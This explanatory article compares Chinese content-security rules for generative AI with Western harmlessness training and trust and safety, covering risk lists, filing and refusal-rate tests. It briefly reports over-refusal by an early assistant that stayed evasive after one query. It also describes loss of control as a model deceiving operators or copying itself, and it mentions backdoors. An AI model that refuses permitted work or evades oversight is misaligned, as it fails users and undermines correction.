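# Chinese content security compared with Western harmlessness training and trust and safety

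## What do content security, harmlessness training and trust and safety mean?

Content security, harmlessness training and trust and safety all limit what an online service will publish or what an AI model will help with. In Chinese regulation, content security (内容安全) means keeping illegal and "unhealthy" information, including political content, out of whatever a service publishes or generates. Trust and safety, which began at Western internet platforms, is the work of writing and enforcing rules on users' content and conduct. Harmlessness training is a step in building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. After the model has learned language from a huge body of text, its developer trains it further to decline or limit help that the developer judges harmful.

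Content security is a legal aim, harmlessness training is a technique, and trust and safety is usually a department. A company may pursue content security with whatever technique works, and a developer could use harmlessness training for almost any aim. For example, a Chinese developer that trains its chatbot to decline questions about the Tiananmen protests of 1989 is pursuing content security, using a method close to the one a Californian developer uses to make a chatbot decline questions about nerve gas.

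### Content security

The Chinese practice predates today's AI chatbots by more than twenty years. *Internet Information Service Management Measures* (2000), a decree by China's cabinet, the State Council, translated by DigiChina, already sets out the basic design. Article 15 lists nine kinds of forbidden content, from subverting state authority and spreading rumours to obscenity and slander. Article 16 requires a company that finds such content on its site to stop spreading it, keep the records and report it to the state. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit or have its website shut down. The decree also required non-commercial sites to register with the authorities. Regulators now use the Chinese word for that registration, 备案 ("filing"), for AI services too.

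The state sets the prohibitions, and companies review and delete the content. MacKinnon (2008) gives the hypothetical example of a blogger who questions the crackdown on Tibetan protesters in Lhasa. The authorities expect the company hosting her blog to censor the post, and they call its executives if it does not. In *China's Censorship 2.0*, MacKinnon (2009) systematically tested Chinese blog hosts and found that censorship varied widely between companies and that a great deal of politically sensitive material survived. For *Delegated Censorship*, Sun and Zhao ran an online political publication and recorded which of its articles were censored. They found that scrutiny varied with an article's timing and target.

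In July 2023 China extended this model to AI with its Interim Measures for generative AI, which apply to services offered to the public inside the country. The first article, as given in Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, lists the healthy development of the technology and national security among the aims. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* describes the rules as a continuation of the older censorship regime, with the same delegation to companies. Before opening to the public, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), China's main internet content regulator. By the CAC's count, 238 generative AI services completed the filing in 2024.

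A national standard in force since November 2025 gives the closest thing to a definition of what content security keeps out. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published it in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard defines "illegal and unhealthy information" mainly as information that carries any of 29 listed risks, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, leaked trade secrets and defamation. Content security is therefore broader than political censorship, though political risks get the closest attention. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* found that many requirements in the May 2024 draft cover only political and discrimination risks, and that some demand more rigorous tests for the political ones.

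### Anquan, or safety and security

The second half of the Chinese term, *anquan* (安全), covers both "safety" and "security", so English translators have to choose one. CSET says in a translator's note that it uses "safety" in most places because the drafters mainly discuss how to prevent accidents and unforeseen problems, while "security" would suggest deliberate abuse or sabotage. The drafters' own English title uses "security". Bit Wise followed the drafters for simplicity, but acknowledged that some of the listed risks are closer to safety.

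CSET's reasoning fits the part of the standard about inaccurate content in medical or financial services, but it fits the top of the list poorly. A chatbot can produce a call to overthrow the government without having malfunctioned or been attacked. The rule protects the political order, which neither "safety" nor "security" covers as engineers use those words.

The ambiguity matters when foreigners interpret what Chinese companies have promised. In December 2024, a group of companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed a pledge on *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace read it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers agree on guarding against catastrophic risks, such as people losing control of an AI system. China Media Project, which follows Chinese media and official language,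 objected that 10 of the 17 signatories had also contributed to the new standard, whose list of *anquan* risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". This overlap is good evidence that the signatories knew the word's political sense, but weaker evidence that they meant only that sense, so Singer could still be right about part of the pledge.

Chinese companies sometimes give their content security services English names that Western customers would recognise. Alibaba Cloud, for example, calls its image-checking service *Content Moderation* in English and says that it "enhances content security". The service looks for pornography, terrorism and violence, but also for politically sensitive material, which a Western customer might not expect.

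### Trust and safety

Western platforms were policing their users before the work had a name. Zuckerman built the content moderation department of Tripod.com, one of the first websites to host material made by its users, between 1995 and 1999. Tech Policy Press' *Learning from the Past to Shape the Future* credits Section 230 of the Communications Act, passed in 1996, with the legal certainty that let websites write content policies and hire people to enforce them, while speakers stayed responsible for their own posts. American companies could leave up or remove most content as they saw fit, whereas under the Chinese decree of 2000 a company that left up a forbidden post risked losing its permit.

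Business considerations largely determined what a company chose to do. *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, by Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, describes the auction site eBay as a prominent early user of the phrase "trust and safety". A 1999 press release announced a "trust and safety program" that offered escrow services and customer support, and in 2002 eBay hired a former federal prosecutor to lead a team that looked for fraud before money changed hands. "Trust" meant trust among buyers and sellers, and between them and eBay, while "safety" meant keeping them from harm. *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"* (Guarna, 2026) argues that eBay built this program in response to corporate pressures as it grew from a startup into a public company, and in doing so gave up an earlier hope that online communities would govern themselves.

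The first trust and safety teams dealt with fraud, spam, phishing and malware, according to *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a handbook from TSPA, the field's professional association. After social media arrived in the mid-2000s, they took a larger role in writing policies as well as enforcing them. The priorities Cryst and colleagues set for their journal include child exploitation, self-harm, terrorism, hate speech and misinformation. Few people object to the work on child exploitation or fraud. Hate speech and misinformation are harder to define without taking a political position, and work on them prompts much of the accusation that Western moderation is itself censorship. Staff at AI developers now do trust and safety work too, writing usage policies for chatbots and closing the accounts of people who break them.

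### Harmlessness training

Harmlessness training grew out of research at Anthropic, an American AI developer. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed calling an AI system "aligned" if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They described a harmless assistant as one that avoids offensive or discriminatory output and politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb. They acknowledged that ideas of harm vary across people and cultures, and that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how it defines alignment. Their first attempt involved little training. They placed 14 invented conversations showing good conduct before the user's text. None of the 14 included a refusal of a dangerous request, but the language models often steered away from harm anyway.

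Harmlessness training itself followed in April 2022 with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired crowdworkers to provoke a language model into harmful answers and to mark, at each step, which of two answers was worse. They then used those judgments in further training. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined and for the most part let the workers interpret it as they saw fit. Harmlessness training was not yet widespread. The paper points out that InstructGPT, OpenAI's comparable system, had none, though Google's LaMDA pursued a similar goal by other means.

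Because the crowdworkers had rewarded evasion, Anthropic's assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable query it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) reported this problem and tested a remedy. The researchers replaced the workers' judgments of harm with a "constitution" of about ten written principles, which a language model applied to its own answers. They wanted the assistant to give reasons when it refused a request. They wrote that a developer cannot avoid choosing some set of principles, even if the principles stay hidden or implicit. They acknowledged choosing theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and thought that a larger group of stakeholders should redo the work.

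Within a year, a short text by company researchers had replaced the judgment of anonymous crowdworkers as the standard for what counted as "harmful". No regulator took part at either stage, so harmlessness training began very differently from content security. That difference does not settle whether a handful of researchers had any better right to decide what was harmful.

### Where a developer can restrict a model

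A developer can intervene in the training data, in post-training, or in filters around the finished service. If it removes texts on a subject before training begins, the model has little or nothing to repeat. Post-training is everything done to the model after its first pass through the data, including harmlessness training. At this stage the model may well have absorbed the information already, but it is trained not to reveal it. Filters don't change the model. They are keyword lists or classifiers (models that sort text into categories) that check what the user types or what the model produces, and block it if necessary. The Chinese standard covers all three. In CSET's edition, a provider must filter all training data, may fine-tune the model on specially labelled safety examples, and must screen what users type and suspend those who keep entering forbidden material. The guardrail product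 in Alibaba Cloud's *Content Moderation* range, for example, filters both the input to a model and the content it generates. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, used their constitutional method only in post-training. A user who receives only a short apology can seldom tell which kind of restriction produced it.

### Three senses of "censorship"

Critics of either system call it censorship, but they use the word in different senses. The narrowest is restriction that a state compels. A much broader sense covers any suppression of information by a body with the power to suppress it, whether a ministry, a publisher or a platform. Pan and Xu start near the broad sense, with "the selective exclusion of information", then adopt a version of the narrow one for their study of Chinese models, "government-mandated content restrictions implemented by companies under regulatory compulsion". Self-censorship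 is when a company or a writer holds something back for fear of punishment, although nobody has ordered it. Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* (2006) described foreign internet companies in China that used their technology to predict what the government would want removed, and then removed it. The Strategist's *Internet censorship* also linked self-censorship to the CAC's 2017 rules, which stressed again that companies are responsible for what their users post.

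The word "censorship" cannot settle the comparison alone, because the answer depends on which definition is chosen. If an American developer voluntarily decides that its chatbot will not write jokes about a certain religion, that is not censorship in the state-compulsion sense. It would still not be censorship if every large American developer adopted the same rule, or extended it to a political party. Private Western policies are excluded by definition, so this sense does not address concerns about a few companies' power over what a billion people can ask. In the broad sense, refusing to write the jokes is censorship, but so are a Chinese chatbot's silence on Tiananmen and the removal of instructions for nerve gas, and the definition gives no reason to object to one more than another.

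A narrower definition of "censorship" covers only state restriction of *lawful* expression, which excludes a government's ban on, say, images of child abuse. This definition works fairly well where the law protects political speech. But in China, the decree of 2000 itself made much political speech unlawful, so a critic who applies this definition there must appeal to a standard outside Chinese law, such as international human rights, and defend that standard.

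Self-censorship further blurs the line between the public and the private because it depends on motive. A Western company that cuts an answer because its lawyers fear a lawsuit is censoring itself in much the way a Chinese blog host does when it fears losing its permit, although the penalties may differ greatly. Outsiders rarely see the motive and have to infer it from the law, the pattern of answers and sometimes an insider's account. Even for China, where the legal duty is written down, Pan and Xu caution that their comparison of models is observational and does not prove that regulation caused the refusals they counted.

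## What does each side tell a model not to say?

The Chinese standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, lists 31 risks that a model's answers should avoid, and only three are openly about protecting the state. Most of the rest, such as defamation, leaked personal data and discrimination against the sick, would be familiar to a Western trust and safety team. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, also forbids terrorism, defamation and breaches of privacy. Unlike the Chinese standard, it has no rule against harming a country's image, but it has explicit rules on biological weapons, cyberattacks and suicide, which the Chinese list does not name.

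### The 31 risks in the Chinese standard

The list is Appendix A in CSET's edition and has five groups. The first group covers content that violates "socialist core values" and contains eight risks. Three concern the state: inciting people to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system; endangering national security and interests or harming the national image; and inciting separatism or undermining national unity and social stability. The next four are promoting terrorism or extremism, promoting ethnic hatred, promoting violence or pornography, and spreading false and harmful information. The eighth is any other content that Chinese laws and administrative regulations prohibit.

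Nine risks of discrimination follow, covering ethnicity, beliefs, nationality, regional origin, gender, age, occupation, health and "other types". The five commercial risks include infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets and using algorithms or data to compete unfairly. Seven more concern other people's physical and mental health, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy, personal information and other legitimate rights. The last two apply to services with higher safety needs, such as medical information and psychological counselling. They are content that grossly contradicts scientific knowledge or "mainstream perception", and content that has no gross error but does not help the user.

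Each of the first four groups in Appendix A ends with a catch-all, and each risk gets only a line or two. The appendix does not explain what counts as harming the national image, for example, so developers have to work that out from other sources. The answer also changes over time. Bit Wise links the monthly updates of developers' test questions to changing censorship directives.

### OpenAI's rules

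OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and its public usage policies set out what people may do with them. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* starts from a few "red lines". OpenAI's models should never help with cyber, biological or nuclear weapons, terrorism, child abuse, persecution or mass surveillance, among other things. OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator thezvi compared the two versions and found the red lines unchanged.

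The rest of the Model Spec has several levels of authority. "Root" rules apply to everyone. OpenAI can vary "system" rules by product or by the user's age. Businesses that build on the model, and ordinary users, can change many of the remaining defaults. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the default against swearing. Appendix A has no such levels, so a user cannot lift the restriction on any of its risks by asking.

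OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, mostly restrict purposes, whereas Appendix A mostly restricts content. OpenAI may allow a paragraph attacking a mayor as a draft for somebody's speech, but it prohibits sending that paragraph to thousands of voters. Under Appendix A, the paragraph would be judged by whether the text itself carries one of the 31 risks.

Both sides also allow for rules that their lists don't spell out, including those in local law. The Chinese catch-all on prohibited content incorporates all of Chinese law. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adapt its models to local laws, promised to be open about significant adaptations, and said the public Model Spec might not include every detail. According to thezvi, the 2026 revision puts more emphasis on applicable law among the root rules.

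Anthropic, which developed harmlessness training, now relies less on rules of this kind. thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution of Anthropic's model, Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. In October, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* described the revision as an echo of Anthropic's approach. thezvi thought the contrast had, if anything, widened. This reading is better supported, because it rests on a comparison of the old and new wording, and the guidelines under the five values are still rules. Those rules also make OpenAI easier than Anthropic to compare with a list of 31 forbidden risks, though other American developers are free to set different limits.

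### Where the lists overlap

The closest match is in rules that protect one person from another.

| Found in | Subject | Appendix A | OpenAI's rules | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Terrorism | Promoting terrorism or extremism | Use for terrorism or violence | The public |
| Both | Privacy | Infringing privacy or rights over personal information | Compromising privacy, including unauthorised profiling | The person described |
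| Both | Defamation | Defaming a person's reputation or honour | Defamation | The person described |
| Both | Intellectual property | Infringing others' rights | Attempts to infringe others' rights | Creators and companies |
| Both, in part | Discrimination | Nine separate risks | Harassment and hate-based violence | Members of the targeted group |
| Both, in part | Falsehood | "False and harmful information" | Deceit, fraud, scams and impersonation | The public; in China also the state |
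| Mainly China | Subversion | Inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system | Only where violence or other illegal activity is involved | The state and ruling party |
| Mainly China | Separatism | Inciting separatism or undermining national unity | Only where violence or other illegal activity is involved | The state |
| Mainly China | National image | Harming the national image | No counterpart | The state |
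| Mainly China | Adult pornography | Promoting obscenity or pornography | Only sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content | Public morals, as the state defines them |
| Mainly OpenAI | Weapons | Not named | Developing, obtaining or using weapons | The public |
| Mainly OpenAI | Cyberattacks | Not named | Breaching or damaging another's system | Owners and users of the system |
| Mainly OpenAI | Loss of control | Not named | The model must support human oversight, correction and shutdown | The public |
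| Mainly OpenAI | Child sexual abuse material | Not named, but the pornography item covers it | Any creation or support of it | Children |
| Mainly OpenAI | Self-harm | Not named, but the item on health could cover it | Promoting or facilitating it | The user |
| Mainly OpenAI | Surveillance and social scoring | Not named, but the privacy items could cover some of it | Both, along with some predictions of who will commit a crime | The person, sometimes against the state |

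Discrimination is a weaker match than it first appears, because OpenAI's usage policies prohibit harassment and hate-based violence but have no general rule against discriminatory statements. A chatbot's joke that people from one province are stingy would fall under the Chinese item on regional origin, but it would not clearly break any OpenAI usage policy.

The two sides disagree about adult pornography. The Chinese item covers pornography of any kind. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, summarises OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 as allowing erotica in appropriate contexts but prohibiting sexual content involving minors. On child sexual abuse material, the two sides differ mainly in whether the rule names it. OpenAI also reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house.

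Most of the Chinese rules on children are outside Appendix A. In its section on services, the standard requires providers whose service is suitable for minors to let guardians limit how much time minors spend on it, and to display content that is good for minors' physical and mental health. OpenAI's prohibitions include promoting unhealthy dieting to teenagers and shaming their appearance. Both sides aim to protect minors, and neither set of rules has much to do with politics.

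### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

No item in Appendix A names chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons, though some broad items could still cover them. A request for a nerve gas recipe might fall under endangering national security, endangering another person's health, or content that other laws prohibit. The terrorism item fits less well because it covers *promoting* terrorism, which a list of ingredients doesn't do. Malicious software fits best under the catch-all for content that other laws prohibit, and the privacy items could also apply if the software steals personal data.

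Loss of control fits Appendix A worst of all. The appendix covers the content of training data and answers, but loss of control involves a model's actions, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself to another computer. Elsewhere the standard requires providers to inspect models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and to watch for malicious inputs. Those measures deal mostly with tampering by outsiders and would not necessarily catch a model that had learned to deceive without tampering.

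A Chinese technical document of February 2024, which the standard largely replicates, told developers to pay attention to a model's ability to deceive humans, replicate or modify itself, write malware, and create biological or chemical weapons. It gave no detailed requirements, and Bit Wise found that the draft standard of May 2024 dropped the passage. The final Appendix A does not restore it. The omission is only weak evidence about China's priorities, because the government can address weapons in other rules, but it does affect what developers must test under this standard. The questions that a model must refuse have to cover only the first two groups, on core values and discrimination, so a developer could meet that minimum without including any question about nerve gas.

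OpenAI's usage policies explicitly prohibit help with conventional weapons and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. The October 2026 revision of its Model Spec added a section on human oversight. According to thezvi, the section requires models to support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and to flag evidence of their own misalignment.

### Whom does each rule protect?

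Some of the rules in Appendix A protect the same people in China as they would in the West. A rule against publishing a stranger's medical records protects that stranger, and a rule against helping terrorists protects the public. If all of Appendix A were like this, Chinese and Western rules would differ mostly in emphasis.

The three items on subversion, national image and separatism mainly protect the state and its ruling party. Appendix A does not name the Communist Party, but China's constitution makes the party's leadership the defining feature of the country's socialist system, so a call to end one-party rule is a call to overthrow that system. The item on national image also covers national security, which protects ordinary people too, since they suffer when an enemy learns military secrets. But a true report of official corruption can damage the country's image while benefiting its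 citizens.

A ban on "false and harmful information" can protect either the public or the state. A false claim that bleach cures cancer harms whoever believes it. But the ban could also cover an accurate account of police violence if officials had called it a rumour, so its effect depends heavily on who decides what is false. Defamation rules on both sides have a similar weakness. They protect a shopkeeper wrongly accused of theft, but they can also help a minister who took bribes if the accuser cannot prove it.

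Some of OpenAI's rules protect OpenAI. The 2025 Model Spec gave three goals, and one was to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. The usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", which keeps out attackers posing as researchers but could also deter genuine critics. They also forbid customers to train competing models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI justifies this on safety grounds, because another model may acquire the capabilities without the safeguards. That danger is real, but the rule applies to models intended as alternatives to OpenAI's own. If safety were the only reason, it would apply to any capable model that lacked safeguards, whether or not it competed.

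OpenAI's rules on surveillance protect people against institutions, including governments. They prohibit social scoring and real-time biometric identification in public spaces, and the red lines rule out mass surveillance. Appendix A does not describe the state as a danger to people. OpenAI does make exceptions for police, intelligence and national security bodies, which may use its models with its approval. It also supports uses that, among other things, "strengthen democratic governance". This is an openly stated political preference for a form of government, but it does not forbid users to criticise the government they have.

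### Subjects a Chinese model should not refuse

The Chinese standard requires a model to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to elicit illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others. A developer therefore cannot comply by making its chatbot silent about politics. CSET's text describes two sets of at least 500 test questions each, one that the model must refuse and one that it should not refuse. The second set must cover China's system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnicity, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", the people whom the state honours for dying in its cause. It must also cover gender, age, occupation and health.

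Many of these subjects also appear in Appendix A. The model should discuss China's image without harming it, and explain the country's political system without inciting people to overthrow it. It should answer a user who asks how the National People's Congress works, but must refuse to write a leaflet urging people to abolish it. A question about whether Chinese citizens can vote the party out of power is harder. It isn't obviously extreme, so the model should answer it, but a blunt answer might harm the national image. The developer needs a wording that informs the user without breaking the rule, and the safest choice is probably the official account.

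The list also has a more innocent purpose, which is to prevent over-refusal. A chatbot that refused every question containing the word "China" would be useless to students and embarrassing to its developer, and Western developers try to reduce over-refusal too. An exemption for specialised models supports this reading. The developer of a car repair model, for example, may leave unrelated subjects off the list, but must then include them among the questions that the model refuses. The standard therefore accepts silence about Chinese history from a car repair model. A general chatbot has to answer questions on the subject without giving banned answers, which pushes its developer towards approved ones.

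OpenAI prescribes answers too, most clearly on suicide. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that when a user is at risk, ChatGPT should avoid helping with the harmful act, try to calm the situation, and point the user to local crisis services or someone they trust. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company extended this guidance to signs of delusion and mania. The model should acknowledge the user's feelings without reinforcing false or dangerous beliefs. OpenAI's answer on suicide is meant to keep the user alive, while an approved answer about the Chinese Communist Party's record mainly benefits the party.

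### Contested political questions

OpenAI tells its models to answer questions about ordinary political disputes and, by default, not to take sides. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 revision, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions, without promoting an agenda. The October 2026 revision kept objectivity as the default. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users and businesses may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because it guesses that the user would like it.

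In an example from the new Model Spec, which thezvi reproduces, a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far judges should defer to government agencies. In the answer OpenAI marks as good, the model explains why supporters think the decision restores the role of judges and why critics think it weakens expert regulation. In the bad answer, the model says that the court's conservative majority has made it harder for agencies to do their jobs.

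Chinese developers must instead bring their models' answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". The two approaches give the same result on the boiling point of water but may differ on the Cultural Revolution, because the Chinese state greatly influences which views become mainstream in China, and a user cannot ask for a different perspective if it falls under Appendix A. OpenAI's rule would let an American user request the strongest case for abolishing the US Senate, but the strongest case for ending one-party rule would probably count as incitement in China.

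OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate for a town council may get help with her speech, her budget and ideas for a slogan, but she may not have the model write a different text message for each group of voters, even if she reads every message before sending it. The restriction applies to all users, whichever party they support. OpenAI says it imposed the restriction to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. The restriction probably also protects OpenAI from blame for large amounts of automated propaganda, and the text doesn't show which reason mattered more.

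The default of objectivity gives less guidance when the two sides disagree about facts. If a user asks whether an election was rigged and the evidence shows that it was not, giving both claims equal space misleads the user, but a model that follows the evidence will look biased to people who believe in the fraud. thezvi's main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The Democrat example fits that description. OpenAI has also warned, as Infobae notes, that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

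## How does China make developers comply?

Chinese developers may not open a general chatbot to the public until they have assessed it and filed it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). After launch, they must keep checking what users type and what the model answers, and regulators can suspend or close a service that breaks the rules. Developers face demands at every stage, from choosing training data to dealing with users who keep asking forbidden questions.

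### The Interim Measures

The company's duties come from the Interim Measures of 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold "Core Socialist Values" (China Law Translate's unofficial translation). The national standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups that follow Article 4's five paragraphs in order, so the list is largely an itemised version of the article.

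Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the *producer* of online content. The Hangzhou company would therefore be responsible for its chatbot's replies much as if it had written them, whereas a Chinese blog host is penalized for failing to remove a customer's post.

Article 17 imposes the duty to assess and file on services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define the phrase, but a chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people would almost certainly qualify, while a tool that only sharpens photographs might not. The earlier *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* would have required the assessment for every generative AI product offered to the public.

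Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws set no penalty, regulators may warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to fix the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they order it to suspend the service. The police and the courts can also act if somebody has broken public security or criminal law.

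### Services outside the duty

The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. They don't apply to a bank that uses a model for its own staff or a university that trains one for research. The wording also seems to exempt a Chinese developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to users abroad. Anyone with suitable computers can run a model whose weights are public. An American company that runs Chinese weights for American customers needs no Chinese filing, but a company that uses the same weights for a public chatbot in China does. If the developer trained the model to pass Chinese tests, the effects of that training remain in the weights wherever the model runs.

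The rules also apply to foreign companies that serve the Chinese public. Under Article 20, the CAC can have other agencies use "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which in practice can mean blocking it. According to IT之家's *苹果 iPhone 15 Pro 及后续机型国行版备案大模型编号* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Apple complied through its Shanghai subsidiary, which completed the filing for Apple Intelligence on 8 July 2026. In September, the regulatory records of newer Chinese iPhones began listing filing numbers for Apple's service and two Alibaba models.

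### The standing of a recommended standard

The test scores are in GB/T 45654-2025, not in the Measures. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which does not bind companies by itself. Bit Wise expected the 2024 draft to become binding in practice, and how regulators used its predecessor, a technical document of February 2024, supports that. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, that document had no legal force either, but it was the only detailed guide to the security assessment, and regulators used it to judge services.

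The final standard states that it supports filing, registration and testing. The Hangzhou company could try to prove its compliance with the Measures another way, but it would have to persuade officials who already have a checklist.

### Screening the training data

The company starts by choosing its sources. The standard treats a website, a data supplier or an open-source dataset as one source. Before collecting anything, the company must check a random sample from each source, and if more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, it may not collect from that source. It must check again after collection, and it may not train on the data if it exceeds the same limit.

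For example, if the company samples 1,000 posts from a forum and finds forbidden content in 60, it may not use any of the forum. If only 40 contain it, the company may collect the forum and filter out the forbidden posts. An overseas news site that often reports on Chinese dissidents would probably exceed the limit, so the model could not be trained on the site's football results either.

After the training data is filtered, people must inspect at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% of those items must be clean. Software must also check at least 10% of all the data, and 98% of what it checks must be clean. A manual sample of 4,000 can therefore pass with up to 160 bad items, so a training set that meets the standard may still contain forbidden content, and the model may learn some of it.

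### Keywords and test questions

The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks to core values and at least 100 for each of the nine discrimination risks. These minimums total only 2,500, so the company has wide discretion over the rest. The list need not include any keywords for commercial violations or breaches of privacy.

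To test the model's answers, the company must write at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. It also prepares the two sets of at least 500 questions for testing refusals, and it must update all its questions at least once a month.

### A model that passes and one that fails

CSET's edition includes the sample sizes and pass marks. In the output test, people judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly drawn questions, and software judges its answers to at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. For the refusal tests, people draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

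The results below belong to two invented models, each tested on the smallest permitted samples.

| Test | Sample | Required | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 940 | 990 |
| Clean answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 925 | 985 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 | 291 | 300 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 | 9 | 24 |
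| Result | | All four | Pass | Fail |

Model B gives fewer bad answers than Model A and refuses everything it should. It fails because it also refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer, or 8%. Its developer would have to make it answer at least nine more of them. (Both models would also need the right paperwork and proper labels on generated images and videos.)

A refusal normally contains none of the listed risks, so it presumably counts as a clean answer. A chatbot that refused every question would then get full marks in the first three rows and fail only the fourth.

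Passing also depends partly on luck, because the samples are small. A model that refuses exactly 5% of all the questions it should answer would exceed 15 refusals in about 43% of random samples of 300. A model that refuses 3% would exceed 15 in only about 2% of samples. A careful developer therefore aims for a refusal rate well below the limit.

Developers have another reason to aim for higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, told its customers that provincial offices of the CAC often demand them. Bit Wise reports that NetEase recommended refusing at least 97% of forbidden questions and using 5,000 to 10,000 test questions instead of 2,000.

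These tests measure answers to plain questions. Bit Wise pointed out that the draft did not require developers to try to trick a model into a forbidden answer, so a model could pass and still give one to a user who claimed to be doing academic research.

### Filing

The Hangzhou company submits its data-labelling rules, its keyword list and its test questions to the authorities. It may run the tests itself or hire an outside agency, though industry insiders told Bit Wise that practically nobody hired one. Officials then get access to the model and run their own tests before launch, so a company that has passed its own tests can still be turned away.

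The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) counts 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had completed a local registration, which is for products that directly call a model somebody else has already filed. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that these totals do not show how many models or companies China has. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

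After launching a service, the company must display the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product page. Users can then check whether the service has gone through the filing process, but they can't see which questions officials asked.

### Inspections, campaigns and closures

If the chatbot produces illegal content after launch, Article 14 requires the company to stop it, correct the model through further training, and report it to the authorities. Officials can also inspect the service and ask about its training data, labelling rules and algorithms.

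A September 2025 practice guide sets out when providers should immediately report incidents such as serious violations of core socialist values or large data leaks. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of that year, they should do so if such an incident occurs five times within 24 hours, affects more than 10,000 users or could have a bad effect on society. The last condition is vague enough to cover almost any embarrassing political answer.

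The CAC also runs national campaigns called "Clear and Bright" (清朗). Its 2025 campaign on AI misuse had two phases. The first dealt with problems in AI products, including unfiled models and weak control of training data. The second dealt with misuse of those products, such as spreading rumours or impersonating others.

MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) gives the national results of the first phase, and TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) gives the results for Shanghai. The CAC started a similar campaign in April 2026. *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*, from the state-run newspaper Global Times, covers that campaign's first phase. *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, covers the second.

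| Campaign | AI products, websites and apps acted against | Items of content removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first phase, national (MLex) | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 |
| 2025, Shanghai, to mid-June (TechNode) | About 2,700 | Over 820,000 | Over 1,400 |
| 2026, first phase, national (Global Times) | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| 2026, second phase, to early September (Xinhua) | Over 2,400 | Over 5.6 million | Over 49,000 |

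The totals come from the regulators, who have an interest in reporting large numbers. The 14,000 products include apps and small custom chatbots, and the reasons for removal ranged from missing registration to poor labelling. The totals do not show how many companies were punished because their model gave a forbidden political answer. According to Mondaq, local penalties in 2025 mostly concerned content controls and filing.

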